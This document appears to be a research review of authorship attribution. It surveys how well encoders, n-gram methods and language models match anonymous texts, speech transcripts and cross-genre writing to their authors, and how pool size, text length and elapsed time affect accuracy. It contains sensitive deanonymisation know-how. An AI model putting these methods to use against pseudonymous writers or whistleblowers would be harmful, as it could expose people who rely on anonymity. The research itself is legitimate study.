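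Two other results from the same paper support this suspicion. E5, a general-purpose encoder with no authorship training, reached an R@20 of 16.7% with one averaged vector per passage, while the averaging model trained on this data reached 12.1%. When the researchers kept that trained model and changed only its scoring to late interaction, R@20 rose to 14.7%. Late interaction therefore probably helps, but its advantage over a well-tuned averaging model would likely be smaller. The researchers did not test LUAR.

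Late interaction also needs more storage and computation. Storing a million 512-token texts takes 768 GB with one vector per token, compared with about 1.5 GB with one vector per text. Patches of two tokens halve the storage, cut the computation for comparing two texts to a quarter, and do slightly better than single tokens at every length in the table.

In searches of 1,000 passages, the two-token model ranked the right one first for 20.8% of queries and in the top five for 39.8%, but below 500th for 8.0%. About 61% of the wrong passages that Kulumba and colleagues examined came from the query's own field, compared with 20% of random pairs, so the model still uses subject as a clue. Some of the errors are debatable, because 11.4% of the wrong passages ranked second to fifth shared at least one author with the query. The test counts them as wrong because the full list of authors differs.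 About half of the triplets have a single author, and in the rest nobody knows which co-author wrote a given passage.

The models were also tested, without further training, on fan fiction triplets from the 2019 PAN contest. The averaging model picked the right text 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. E5 reached 62.8%, token-level late interaction 71.9% and two-token patches 74.0%. The late-interaction models evidently learned something from academic papers that carries over to stories, even though the two share almost no subject matter.

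### AuthBench: ten languages and 66 genres

The broadest test is AuthBench, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026. It has 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages and 66 genres, which are sorted into nine groups. The encoder compares each of 21,002 query texts with 21,808 candidate texts in all ten languages. Each author has only one or two candidate texts, so the encoder cannot combine a large sample of anyone's writing.

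The 47 neural models in the test were all general-purpose encoders or language models, so the test did not include LUAR or any other encoder trained to recognise authors. The best Success@5 was 25.8%, from multilingual-e5-large, and authorship encoders might do better.

Results vary greatly by genre. The table gives the best neural model's Success@5 in each, and the score of TF-IDF on runs of three to five characters:

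| Genre | Best neural model | Character TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 83.8% | 61.3% |
| Questions and answers | 68.2% | 45.9% |
| Poetry | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Literature | 53.8% | 32.3% |
| News | 31.1% | 16.9% |
| Social media | 23.6% | 19.8% |
| Blogs | 23.2% | 8.9% |
| Shopping reviews | 11.9% | 5.3% |
| Media reviews | 8.8% | 3.5% |

Research papers look easy to match in AuthBench and hard in HALvest-Contrastive, probably because topic helps more in AuthBench, where counting character sequences is enough to find 61% of the matches. The procedure that Huang and colleagues describe also cuts long works into chunks, with no step to prevent a query and its match from coming from the same novel or paper. The two chunks could then share character names or technical terms, so 53.8% is a doubtful measure of how well these models recognise a novelist from a different book.

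Blogs and reviews have some of the lowest scores in the table, although LUAR found 97% of bloggers in the test by Alipoormolabashi and colleagues. That test had less than half as many candidates, at least ten posts on each side of the comparison instead of one, and an encoder trained to tell authors apart. Some rows in the table also use very few queries. The media review scores move in steps of about 1.8 percentage points, which implies about 57 queries, and the poetry scores imply about 36.

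Accuracy also differs by language. The best model for Chinese reached 42.5%, compared with 27.0% for English, 19.6% for Korean and 19.0% for Russian. Huang and colleagues caution that genre and text length vary between languages in their data, so these gaps may not be due to the languages themselves.

### How 25% and 0.968 can both be true

AuthBench also tests verification, where scores are high. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.968 on verification, but it ranked a text by the right author in the top five for only 24.7% of queries.

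Much of the difference comes from the number of candidates. An AUC of 0.968 means that a random different-author pair outscores a random same-author pair 3.2% of the time. In a search of 21,808 texts, that amounts to an average of about 700 wrong texts scoring higher than the right one. To reach the top five, the right text has to outscore more than 99.97% of the others. A quarter of the queries can still have the right text near the top despite that average, because in other queries it ranks thousands of places down.

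The verification test also contains many easy pairs. By default, it pairs each query with every text in the pool by a different author, whatever the language. If the test set has the same mix of languages as the whole collection, about 87% of these different-author pairs are in two languages, such as a Japanese post and a German novel. A model can reject them without any skill at recognising authors. In the extreme case, it never confuses a cross-language pair with a same-author pair, so all of its errors fall on the other 13%, and its AUC for texts in the same language is only about 0.76.

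The scores of other models fit this explanation. Some multilingual encoders learn to give texts with the same meaning similar vectors in any language, which makes cross-language pairs harder to reject. Two of these, bge-m3 and paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet, had AUCs of only about 0.80 and 0.79. BERT, trained only on English, had an AUC of 0.94, although it was no better than bge-m3 at finding authors. Huang and colleagues explain this differently. They argue that ranking depends on the overall arrangement of the vectors, while verification also depends on whether scores are comparable from pair to pair. Both effects could be present. Computing the AUC only on pairs in the same language and genre would show how much of the 0.968 comes from recognising authors.

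## Does matching work on transcribed speech, or when a writer changes genre?

In most tests of authorship encoders, the known writing and the query are the same kind of text, such as a Reddit user's earlier and later comments. In real cases, they often differ. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, give the example of a homeowner who receives an anonymous threat about an untidy yard. The suspect is the next-door neighbour. Presumably no other threats by the neighbour are available, so an investigator can only compare the note with the neighbour's work emails or text messages. The same problem arises with whistleblowers and anonymous bloggers whose only signed writing is reports or tweets.

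Matching is harder when a writer changes genre, partly because the writer's habits change. Someone who fills tweets with exclamation marks, for example, usually leaves them out of reports. Writers in the same genre also share its conventions, so a stranger's tweet may lie closer to the query tweet than the true author's newspaper articles do. Transcribed speech is also harder to match because most encoders were trained on writing, and some of the habits they measure do not exist in speech.

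### Telephone calls with a set topic

*Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) tests encoders trained on writing on the Fisher corpus, which contains 11,699 hand-transcribed phone calls of about ten minutes each. The callers were strangers, and the organisers gave each pair a topic, such as whether they prefer eating at home or in restaurants. The encoder compares two call sides of about 1,400 tokens each, and the score should show whether they have the same speaker. The researchers cut the first five utterances from each transcript because callers often give their names there.

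They built three tests:

- In the no-control test, any two calls can form a pair.
- In the same-topic test, one speaker's two calls always have different topics, and two different speakers' calls always have the same topic.
- In the same-call test, the two different speakers are talking to each other. The same-speaker pairs are those of the same-topic test.

Two transcripts of one speaker share about 11% of their nouns in all three tests. Transcripts of two different speakers share 9% in the no-control test, 12% in the same-topic test and 20% in the same-call test. A program that matches by subject should therefore do fairly well in the no-control test and worse than guessing in the same-call test.

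The table gives the AUC on lowercase transcripts with almost no punctuation. For the fine-tuned rows, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on about 3,300 other pairs from the same kind of test.

| Method | No control | Same topic | Same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Character 4-grams | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| CISR | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SBERT | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
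| LUAR, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| CISR, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| SBERT, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Without fine-tuning, LUAR works reasonably well on transcribed speech when topic can help, but no better than counts of four-character sequences. When the two speakers are on the same call, it is barely better than guessing. CISR's score hardly changes, and its 0.65 is close to the 0.69 it reached on Reddit comments from a single conversation. Even LUAR's 0.80 is weak evidence compared with voice recognition. LUAR's equal error rate in the no-control test was 28%, while systems that analyse the sound of a voice can reach about 1% in good conditions.

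Subject matter may not be the only reason for the low scores in the same-call test. People in conversation tend to adopt each other's manner of speaking, which linguists call accommodation, so two people on the same call may sound more alike than two strangers on separate calls. Aggazzotti and colleagues did not separate the two effects. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that people replying to mailing-list emails did not move towards the sender's style. However, people replying by email have more time and distance than people on a live phone call.

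### Why the hardest test became the easiest

After fine-tuning, LUAR gets its best score in the same-call test, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning solves the problem. Same-speaker pairs in that test always have different topics and different-speaker pairs always share one, so a classifier can learn that a shared topic means two different people. Aggazzotti and colleagues call the test artificial for this reason. SBERT, which encodes meaning, gained the most from fine-tuning. When the researchers applied its same-call classifier to the no-control test, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.53. LUAR's fell from 0.89 to 0.69, so it had learned something more general as well.

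Aggazzotti and Smith's own program, StyloSpeaker, compares transcripts without embeddings. It measures thousands of features in two transcripts, such as function words, character sequences and sentence length, and takes the absolute difference on each one. A logistic regression then gives each difference a weight that people can read. On the lower-case transcripts, the AUC was 0.86 in the no-control test, 0.83 in the same-topic test and 0.86 in the same-call test.

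In the no-control test, many of the heaviest weights were on features of speech, such as "um", "er", "mhm", "yeah" and laughter. In the two tests with topic control, words such as "family" and "computer" were also weighted heavily, but with the opposite sign, so the more two transcripts differed in how often they contained "computer", the more the program favoured a single speaker. That rule would be useless in an investigation, so the small drop from 0.86 to 0.83 understates how much a change of topic matters.

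Aggazzotti and Smith conclude that StyloSpeaker beats the neural models except in the same-call test. On the transcripts with punctuation, it beat fine-tuned LUAR in the no-control test (0.86 to 0.76) and the same-topic test (0.83 to 0.80). On the lower-case transcripts, though, fine-tuned LUAR's earlier score in the same-topic test was higher than StyloSpeaker's (0.87 to 0.83). StyloSpeaker's advantage is that an expert can explain its decisions in court.

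### What transcription removes and adds

Transcription removes spelling, emoji, capitals and punctuation, which are some of the clearest marks of an individual writer online. If a transcript has commas and full stops, the transcriber chose them. But transcripts record things that people edit out of their writing, such as filler words, false starts ("I ju- I just wanted"), laughter and a listener's "uh-huh". Transcription also adds the transcriber's conventions, such as double brackets around words that were hard to hear.

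LUAR performs worse when someone other than the speaker adds punctuation and capitals to a transcript. In the no-control test, its AUC was 0.71 on transcripts with both, 0.80 on the lower-case version, and 0.84 once the researchers also deleted the brackets. They then trained another LUAR on Reddit comments without capitals or most punctuation, but it did no better (0.83), so LUAR evidently does not need those features.

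Training a new LUAR on the phone transcripts raised the AUC to 0.91 in the no-control test. In the same-call test, without a further classifier, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Much of what it learned must therefore have been the topics people talk about.

### Automatic transcripts

Few investigators can have hours of audio transcribed by hand. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran the same calls through five speech recognition systems, which got between 14% and 32% of the words wrong. They then repeated the same-topic test on these transcripts without fine-tuning. LUAR's AUC was 0.71 on the human transcripts and between 0.67 and 0.74 on the automatic ones. The error rate did not predict how well the matching worked. The best score came from a system with a 21% error rate, and the worst from Whisper, OpenAI's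 system, with 26%.

The researchers suggest that transcription errors may help to identify speakers. When one caller pronounced "operas" with an extra syllable, a human transcriber wrote the ordinary word, but one system wrote "soap all barage" for "soap operas". If a person's pronunciation causes the same mistakes on every call, those mistakes become part of the person's profile. But most of the errors were in small words and fillers, such as "yes" for "yeah", and many of these reflect the system's conventions rather than the speaker.

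In a more extreme test, the researchers ran the English audio through a German speech recogniser. It got 90% of the words wrong, turning "extremely" into "extremie", for example, yet most of the matching methods did about as well as before. The researchers then replaced every word with the same word, which left only the number and length of the utterances. The methods still did better than chance until the researchers cut all utterances to ten words. Utterance length may be a useful clue only in this corpus, because it was much weaker in a version of the transcripts that divided the speakers' turns differently.

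None of these trials isolates the effect of transcription mistakes caused by a speaker's pronunciation, and a gain from 0.71 to 0.74 is small. The same recogniser produced both transcripts in each pair, so its mistakes were consistent. In practice, different systems may transcribe the known and anonymous recordings. When the researchers trained a classifier on human transcripts and tested it on automatic ones, LUAR's AUC was about 0.10 lower than when both were automatic.

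The results matter most to people who disguise their voices, because voice-changing software alters the sound but not the words. Someone can still transcribe the call and compare it with other transcripts. An AUC of about 0.7 could help shorten a list of suspects but is much too low to identify the speaker.

### Comparing speech with writing

The phone studies compare speech with speech. Entrants in PAN's 2023 contest had the harder task of deciding whether one person produced two texts of different types, drawn from essays, emails, interviews and speech transcripts. Scores were 0.535 for interview-email pairs and 0.888 for essay-email pairs, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that matching speech to writing is much harder than matching two written genres, but overlap with training data may have raised the essay-email score. Aggazzotti and Smith describe the entries' results as low overall,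 which fits 0.535 better than 0.888.

### One author, several genres: the HIATUS collection

One person's writing in several genres is hard to find because people use different names in different places. HIATUS, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, solved this by having people write texts for it. Its test collection covers five genres, including board game reviews, news stories and instructions. Each writer worked in more than one genre, and real web documents in the same genres serve as wrong answers.

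In one example from *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, the query explains how to make a curtain tie-back, and the right answer is the same person's news report on earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The wrong answers include other people's instructions for making a rug and article on reporting the war in Ukraine. Matching by subject works poorly here. On the long documents, SBERT put the right author in the top eight for 0.2% of queries, and the word-matching formula BM25 never did.

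Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, used the collection to measure the cost of a change of genre. They compared SADIRI, which they introduced there, with a simplified LUAR that reads one document at a time and trains on the same sources. The table gives the average share of queries with a text by the right author in the top eight:

| Encoder | Same genre | Different genre |
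|---|---|---|
| Simplified LUAR | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| Simplified LUAR, content words masked | 45.9% | 19.9% |
| SADIRI | 66.4% | 36.7% |

Both encoders lose around 30 percentage points when the genre changes. The simplified LUAR has the same network as SADIRI, so SADIRI's 14-point lead across genres comes mainly from its harder training examples. Those examples also explain part of SADIRI's lead over the original LUAR. Masking content words lowered the score in both columns.

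Training an encoder on dissimilar texts by the same author can improve matching across genres but worsen it within a single genre. When Fincke and Boschee paired each author's texts at random instead, SADIRI's score rose to 71.3% within the same genre but fell to 31.1% across genres. An investigator who knows whether the genre has changed can therefore choose an encoder trained for that case.

### Re-ranking the shortlist

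SADIRI-v2 also has a second stage, in which a language model reads up to 512 tokens of each text and re-ranks the 100 candidates that the largest encoder places nearest to the query. On the long documents, re-ranking raised the share of queries with the right author in the top eight from 42.1% to 48.3%. On a second HIATUS set, where the median length is 206 words instead of 581, it raised the share from 59.9% to 68.4%, compared with 18.2% for LUAR. The encoder placed the right author among the first 100 for 84.9% of queries on the long documents, which is the highest share a perfect second stage could have reached.

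Whether the second stage helped depended on the wrong answers used to train it. Search engines usually train this kind of model on wrong answers that resemble the query. When the developers did the same, the top-eight share on the long documents dropped to 34.8%, worse than with no second stage. The right answer in SADIRI-v2's training data is always on a different subject from the query, so the model learned to rank highest whatever looked least like the query. The phone-call classifiers learned the same reversed rule. The best results came from an equal mix of wrong answers that resembled the query, wrong answers that resembled the right answer, and random ones.

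The HIATUS texts are also useful as a test because people wrote them for the programme, so a language model is unlikely to have seen them with their authors' names during training.

### Journalists' articles and tweets

For *CROSSNEWS*, Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 100 articles and 100 tweets by each of 500 journalists at the New York Times, the Guardian and the Times of India. Journalists sign their articles and often tweet under their own names. The collection is much larger than PAN's from 2022 and 2023, which drew on 112 people. For the search, each journalist had 30 known texts and 15 texts to identify.

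The table gives R@8 with 500 candidates, where random guessing would give 1.6%. The version of LUAR used here was trained on articles and tweets by about 2,200 other journalists. The n-gram method counts sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. SELMA, the researchers' own method, uses a general-purpose language model that produces embeddings, with an instruction to find texts in a similar style.

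| Known texts | Query | LUAR | N-grams | SELMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Article | 61.3% | 84.7% | 87.9% |
| Tweets | Tweet | 41.6% | 43.6% | 59.4% |
| Articles | Tweet | 23.6% | 20.9% | 42.2% |
| Tweets | Article | 26.0% | 10.4% | 50.1% |

N-grams are excellent at matching articles with articles but poor at matching articles with tweets. In a similar n-gram model, the heaviest weights for pairs of texts included "said" and "trump" for articles, and "#", "@" and "!" for tweets. These mostly reflect the genre, not the person. LUAR also loses more than half its accuracy on articles when the known texts are tweets, but it still finds the right journalist about 15 times as often as guessing would, so some information about the writer does carry over between genres.

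Matching across genres may rely partly on subject matter, since 97.6% of the journalists wrote mainly on one topic and a political reporter probably tweets about politics. The articles are also public and signed, so SELMA's language model may have been trained on some of them with their bylines. HIATUS avoids both problems, so its lower scores are a better guide for people who change subject as well as genre.

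Narrowing the topic had mixed effects in this collection. Ma and colleagues compared 75 journalists writing on all topics with 75 whose articles were all about global politics. In the politics group, LUAR was slightly worse at deciding whether two articles had the same author (70.9% accuracy, against 73.9%) but better at picking the author from the list (43.1%, against 38.5%). The n-gram method improved more on the list, from 45.6% to 65.8%. The researchers suggest that a narrower vocabulary makes an author's favourite phrases stand out, at least when the system has 30 articles to learn them from. The two groups were different people, so some of the difference may have another cause.

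### Several styles for one author

Averaging the vectors of an author's texts works well if the differences between them are accidental. If the author has two settled ways of writing, the average may resemble neither. Suppose someone's formal texts have the vector (1, 0) and their casual ones (0, 1). The average, (0.5, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with a new formal text. Another candidate whose vector is (2, 1) scores 0.89 and ranks higher, although the new text exactly matches the true author's formal style.

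Yadav and colleagues therefore represent each author as a mixture of clusters. The probability that author *a* produces a text with vector *d* is:

$$p(d\mid a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{a,k}\,\mathcal{N}(d;\,\mu_{a,k},\Sigma_{a,k})$$

Each cluster *k* is a normal distribution with centre μ and spread Σ, and π is the share of the author's texts that belong to it. For each author, the program fits the clusters to 50 texts and uses 25 more to choose the number of clusters, from one to seven. About 79% of authors needed at least two clusters, and 18% needed five or more.

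The researchers tested this on 40,000 people, 10,000 each from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia. The table gives the share of queries with the right author in the top eight:

| Encoder | Nearest single text | One cluster per author | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| LUAR | 47% | 55% | 57% |
| SADIRI | 71% | 76% | 78% |

For LUAR and SADIRI, most of the gain comes from replacing the nearest text with one cluster, and the mixture adds only two more points. The clusters may reflect subjects as well as styles. SADIRI with mixtures found 68.4% of 2,669 Reddit users when their known texts and queries came from different subreddits, compared with 75.1% when the same users' comments were split randomly. The test on novels is probably too easy, because it uses paragraphs from 10,000 novels by 10,000 authors, so the known and unknown paragraphs seem to come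 from the same book.

This also doesn't test matching across genres, because the known texts and the queries always come from the same source. A mixture can only include styles that appear in the known writing, so if a person has signed only formal reports, it will have no cluster for their anonymous jokes.

Other results from Yadav and colleagues suggest that a person can be recognisable in one setting but not in another. Reddit users who posted in only a few communities were much easier to recognise than those who posted in many. Novelists were easier to recognise from the middle of a book than from the opening or the end, where conventions may leave less freedom. Among more than 2,000 Wikipedia editors, those whose articles were the easiest to attribute were the hardest to recognise on talk pages, where editors discuss changes informally.

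## How do the number of candidates, the amount of text and elapsed time change accuracy?

Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2011), in *Authorship attribution in the wild*, found that the precision of an attribution depends on how many candidates there are, how much known writing each has and how long the anonymous text is. The time between the known and anonymous writing also affects accuracy, and most large tests keep that time short.

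### Why a larger pool makes the search harder

The true author comes first only if every stranger scores lower, so each added candidate is another chance for a miss. Suppose each stranger has the same chance *p* of outscoring the true author, independently of the others. With *N* candidates, the true author comes first with probability

$$(1-p)^{N-1}$$

If *p* is 1%, this is 99% for two candidates, 91% for ten and 8% for 250.

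PART, the encoder trained on books, blogs and emails, also picked the right author from ten candidates 91% of the time, according to Wang. But Huertas-Tato and colleagues measured 72% accuracy with 250 candidates, nine times what the formula predicts. The right author was in the top five for 87% of texts.

The formula fails because *p* varies from text to text. If *p* were 0.01% for 74% of texts and 4% for the rest, accuracy would be 92% with ten candidates and 72% with 250, close to PART's results. With a few hundred candidates, the model would misattribute nearly all the unremarkable texts, those with the higher *p*, but it would still match most of the distinctive ones until the pool was much larger. Consistent with this, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues found that Reddit users whose vectors lay far from the average of all users were easier to find.

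Wrong candidates also differ in how often they rank near the top. With LUAR, 4,290 of the 111,396 Reddit users appeared in the top ten more than twice as often as they would in a random ordering. Adding one of these users to a pool lowers accuracy more than adding someone with an unusual style.

Accuracy can also fall much faster than PART's did as the number of candidates grows. In Luyckx and Daelemans's *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, a method that counted three-character sequences was about 80% accurate with two candidates and about 11% accurate with 145, according to Wang.

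### From two candidates to 100,000

Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, reported that programs could choose between two candidate authors with nearly 100% accuracy before neural encoders existed, provided there was ample known text. They also tested a program on 10,000 blogs from 2004, with 2,000 words of known writing from each and the last 500 words as the query. The program counted four-character sequences, ranked the bloggers by cosine similarity, and picked the right one for 46% of 1,000 queries.

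Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested author identification on 100,000 blogs in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. Researchers had previously distinguished about 300 authors by style, according to Narayanan's blog post about the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). The team described each post with about 1,200 measures that reveal little about its topic, such as the rates of function words and of words in capitals. They removed three random posts from a blog and had a program search for the blog they came from. The program ranked the right blog first in 20% of cases and in the top 20 in 35%.

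Those three posts were matched against the rest of the same blog, so the researchers also ran a harder test across different blogs. They searched 3.5 million Google profiles and found about 2,000 pairs of blogs by the same person, then used one blog from each pair to look for the other. The right blog ranked first about 12% of the time, even though the query was now a whole blog instead of three posts.

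These results are more than a decade old. In Alipoormolabashi and colleagues' 2025 search of Reddit, LUAR ranked the right user in the top eight 82% of the time (R@8), with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.71. Together, these figures imply that the right user came first in about 55% to 70% of searches. The range reflects the ranks possible when the right user didn't come first, which are second to eighth within the top eight and ninth or lower outside it.

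| Test | Candidates | Query | Known writing per candidate | Right author first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koppel and colleagues | 10,000 bloggers | 500 words | 2,000 words | 46% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, same blog | 100,000 blogs | 3 posts | About 20 posts on average | 20% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, another blog by the author | 100,000 blogs | One blog | One blog | About 12% |
| LUAR, tested by Alipoormolabashi and colleagues | 111,396 Reddit users | 16 comments | 16 comments | 55–70% |

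LUAR does about three times as well as Narayanan and colleagues' program, even with a slightly larger pool of candidates. Some of the improvement comes from LUAR's ability to use topic, which the older study deliberately excluded.

The number of candidates also predicts accuracy poorly when the kind of text changes. LUAR did worse with 20,000 fan fiction authors than with 111,396 Reddit users.

### Letting the program answer "don't know"

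Koppel and colleagues considered 46% inadequate for forensic work, so they allowed their program to decline to answer. They reasoned that a stranger may resemble the query on some features by chance, while the true author should resemble it on most of them. Their filter works like this:

1. Pick 40% of the four-character sequences at random.
2. Rank all the candidates by cosine similarity on those sequences alone, and note who comes first.
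3. Repeat this 100 times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Give each candidate a score equal to the share of rounds in which they came first.
5. Name the candidate with the highest score if it exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, answer "don't know".

With 1,000 candidates and a threshold of 0.90, the program had a precision of 93.2% and named the right author for 39.3% of queries. Given 1,000 queries, it would name someone about 422 times and be right 393 times. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong names but leaves more queries without an answer.

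Narayanan and colleagues used a different measure of confidence, similar to one from earlier work on identifying Netflix users, which measures how far the best match stands out from the second best. When the program named an author only if its confidence was high enough, precision rose from 20% to over 80%, while the share of authors identified halved to 10%. Out of 1,000 anonymous samples, it would name about 125 authors and get about 100 right. When the anonymous text came from a different blog by the same person, precision was over 50%, again with half as many authors identified.

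In these searches the true author was always in the pool, so precision would be lower if some queries came from outsiders.

Koppel and colleagues also used the filter to decide whether two texts have the same author, by deliberately adding posts by other people. For each pair of 500-word blog posts, they chose 25 posts at random from the 250 that most resembled the second post. They ran the 100 rounds to see which of the 26 posts best matched the first. If the second post was the best match in at least 11 rounds, they concluded that one person had written both. Their conclusion was correct for 87.3% of 1,000 pairs, half of which had a single author.

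### How long the anonymous text is

Short texts can make it difficult to choose even between two candidates. When Koppel and colleagues tried to identify who had written each email in an exchange between two of them, their best method was right only about 84% of the time, because some emails were as short as one word. With 20 bloggers and posts of about 250 words, the best accuracy was about 86%.

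The usual reference for literature is a 2015 study by Eder, which repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from known texts. Wang reports that reliable attribution in that study took about 2,500 words for Latin prose and 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish or Hungarian. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of attributions were wrong. Koppel and colleagues' 46% accuracy on 500-word queries is consistent with this, since it would not have met Eder's standard either.

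Some methods need a whole book, such as unmasking, which Koppel and colleagues illustrate with Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables*. A program can distinguish its passages from those of Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter* with over 98% accuracy, partly because one book has more "she" and the other more "he". It can also distinguish the book from novels by Melville and Cooper. But when the analyst removes the most useful words step by step, accuracy falls sharply for the two Hawthorne books and slowly for the comparisons with Melville and Cooper. Measuring this drop separates same-author from different-author pairs more than 90% of the time, but the method does not work on short texts. According to Wang, a later version needs about four printed pages.

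Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *GerAV*, measured the effect of length on German posts from Reddit and Twitter. They used pairs of texts, half of them by one author, and reported the F1 score. This combines precision *P* with recall *R*, which here is the share of same-author pairs that the program recognises:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 was about 0.78 for texts of 25 words and approached 1 at 900 words. A program that called every pair a match would have an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Single Reddit posts in this collection averaged fewer than 70 words, but the researchers also joined each user's posts into profiles averaging 326 words. Most of the longest texts are probably several joined posts, so the rise in F1 reflects having more posts as well as more words.

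The effect of text length also depends on the training data. A language model trained on a mix of mostly short texts did best up to about 100 words, then levelled off at about 500 and got slightly worse. A version trained on joined posts overtook it on longer texts.

Longer queries also produce fewer wrong names in a search. *Authorship Attribution in Law Enforcement Scenarios*, the transcript of a 2007 talk by Koppel, Schler and Messeri, describes searching for one blogger among 10,000. When the system was set to identify 30% of authors correctly, 10% of the names it gave were wrong for queries of 500 to 600 words, compared with 18% for queries of 200 words.

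### Why a short post is not a truncated essay

In a 2019 study that Wang describes, Halvani and colleagues tested short texts by cutting longer ones to 250 characters, or about 40 words. One method's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73 and another's from 0.92 to 0.51, on a scale that resembles accuracy but gives some credit for leaving hard cases unanswered.

This shows that those methods need more than 40 words, but it is weaker evidence about tweets. People fit a complete message into a tweet, often with clipped sentences and abbreviations, while the first 250 characters of an essay are the start of an introduction written without that limit. Schwartz and colleagues (2013) found that sentence length varies much less in tweets than in web prose, with a standard deviation of 6.4 against 21.4.

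The error could be in either direction. A tweet lacks the variation in sentence length that helps distinguish essayists, but it may contain hashtags, emoji and personal abbreviations that an essay would not.

### How much known writing each candidate has

An investigator can often collect more signed writing by a suspect, but seldom more anonymous writing. Suppose, as with the averaged vectors described earlier, that each text's vector is the author's typical vector plus random variation. If the system averages *m* query texts and *n* known texts, the squared error of the comparison is proportional to

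$$\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}$$

With one anonymous comment and 16 known ones, the sum of the reciprocals of the two counts is 1.06. Raising the known comments to 1,000 only reduces it to 1.00, but keeping 16 known comments and raising the anonymous ones to 16 reduces it to 0.125. In this model, the side with less text limits accuracy, and that is usually the anonymous side.

Real systems can gain more from known writing than the model predicts. Wang describes tests of picking a single tweet's author from 50 people. A system using character and word sequences was right 50.7% of the time with 50 known tweets per person and 71.2% with 1,000. A neural network improved from 54.2% to 76.1%. With 1,000 people and 200 known tweets each, the two systems reached 30.3% and 36.5%, respectively. Blogs show a similar gain. Narayanan and colleagues' program was right 20% of the time with an average of 20 known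 posts per blog, and 30% to 35% of the time for blogs with 40 to 50.

The model accounts for the better average that a long history provides, but not for its other benefits. The more tweets someone has signed, the more likely one of them shares an unusual phrase or spelling with the anonymous tweet. These systems also trained on the candidates' tweets, so they could learn which habits set each person apart.

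An encoder that reduces a history to one vector loses some of this advantage. LUAR takes at most 16 excerpts, so a candidate's additional comments add nothing unless the investigator encodes several samples and combines the results.

### Years between the texts

Nini defines an idiolect as a series of grammars over a lifetime, which implies that a profile made from old writing will go out of date. How quickly this happens seems to vary. According to Wang, Barlow's 2013 study of six White House press secretaries found that their preferred expressions lasted at least a year or two.

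Wang also reports a 2025 study of six nineteenth-century French novelists, in which Cafiero and colleagues kept the features constant and varied only the gap between publication dates. The average probability that a classifier gave to the true author fell steadily but modestly, from 0.949 for books published a year or less apart to 0.811 for books fifteen years apart. Verifying a later book against an earlier one was slightly easier than the reverse, by about 1.3 points. Six professional novelists are a small sample to generalise from.

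In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) collected reviews, forum posts and stories that hobby writers had published on a German fan fiction site between 2004 and 2025. They sorted pairs of texts into ten groups by the time between them. The different-author pairs had the same time gaps as the same-author pairs, so the gap didn't indicate whether the same person had written both texts.

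The researchers tested language models they had trained for this task. On reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 for texts less than a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. On stories and forum posts, it fell by about 0.08 from a lower starting point. Much of the decline came right after the first year.

A model with an F1 of 0.69 may still be doing better than guessing, even though calling every pair a match would score 0.67. If it wrongly matched 10% of different-author pairs at every time gap, it would recognise 90% of same-author pairs at an F1 of 0.90 and 58% at an F1 of 0.69. In that case, drift would mostly cause missed matches, which help a writer stay anonymous.

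Each group of reviews contained only 446 pairs. The groups also contain different people, because only someone active on the site for nine years can have written two reviews nine years apart. Part of the decline may therefore reflect who stays that long.

A general correction for age is unlikely to work, because people change in different ways. Klaussner and Vogel (2018), whose study Wang describes, used grammatical features to predict when American authors had published their works. The predictions were accurate to within about four to six years for the authors whose works they had used to fit the formula and for those authors' close contemporaries, but much less accurate for others. An investigator can instead compare the anonymous text with known writing from about the same date.

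Neither study of widening time gaps tested a neural authorship embedding. The large Reddit search compared comments written around the same time, so LUAR's 82% result doesn't account for changes in authors' writing over time.

Kiefer and colleagues also checked whether matching had become harder since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and found no consistent drop in accuracy for texts from 2023 to 2025. But they did not know which texts people had written with AI, and they point out that fan fiction writers may avoid it.

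### One comment or a long-running account

The average Reddit comment has only about 30 words, near the bottom of the German length curve. An F1 of 0.78 on balanced pairs still allows many false matches in a pool of 100,000, so a matcher with only one such comment will seldom rank its author first. PART's results show that the search is much easier if only ten people could have written the comment, but PART's 91% is too high an estimate here because the texts it was tested on were mostly longer than one comment.

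Having little text protects a pseudonymous account only briefly. Sixteen comments of average length fill LUAR's input, and with that much text from both the anonymous account and each candidate, it ranked the right Reddit user first among 111,396 more than half the time. An investigator with hundreds of comments could also repeat the search with different samples and check whether the same user keeps coming first, much as Koppel and colleagues did with random sets of features.

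A difference between the two bodies of writing still protects the account. Narayanan and colleagues started with a whole blog and found its author's other blog only 12% of the time.

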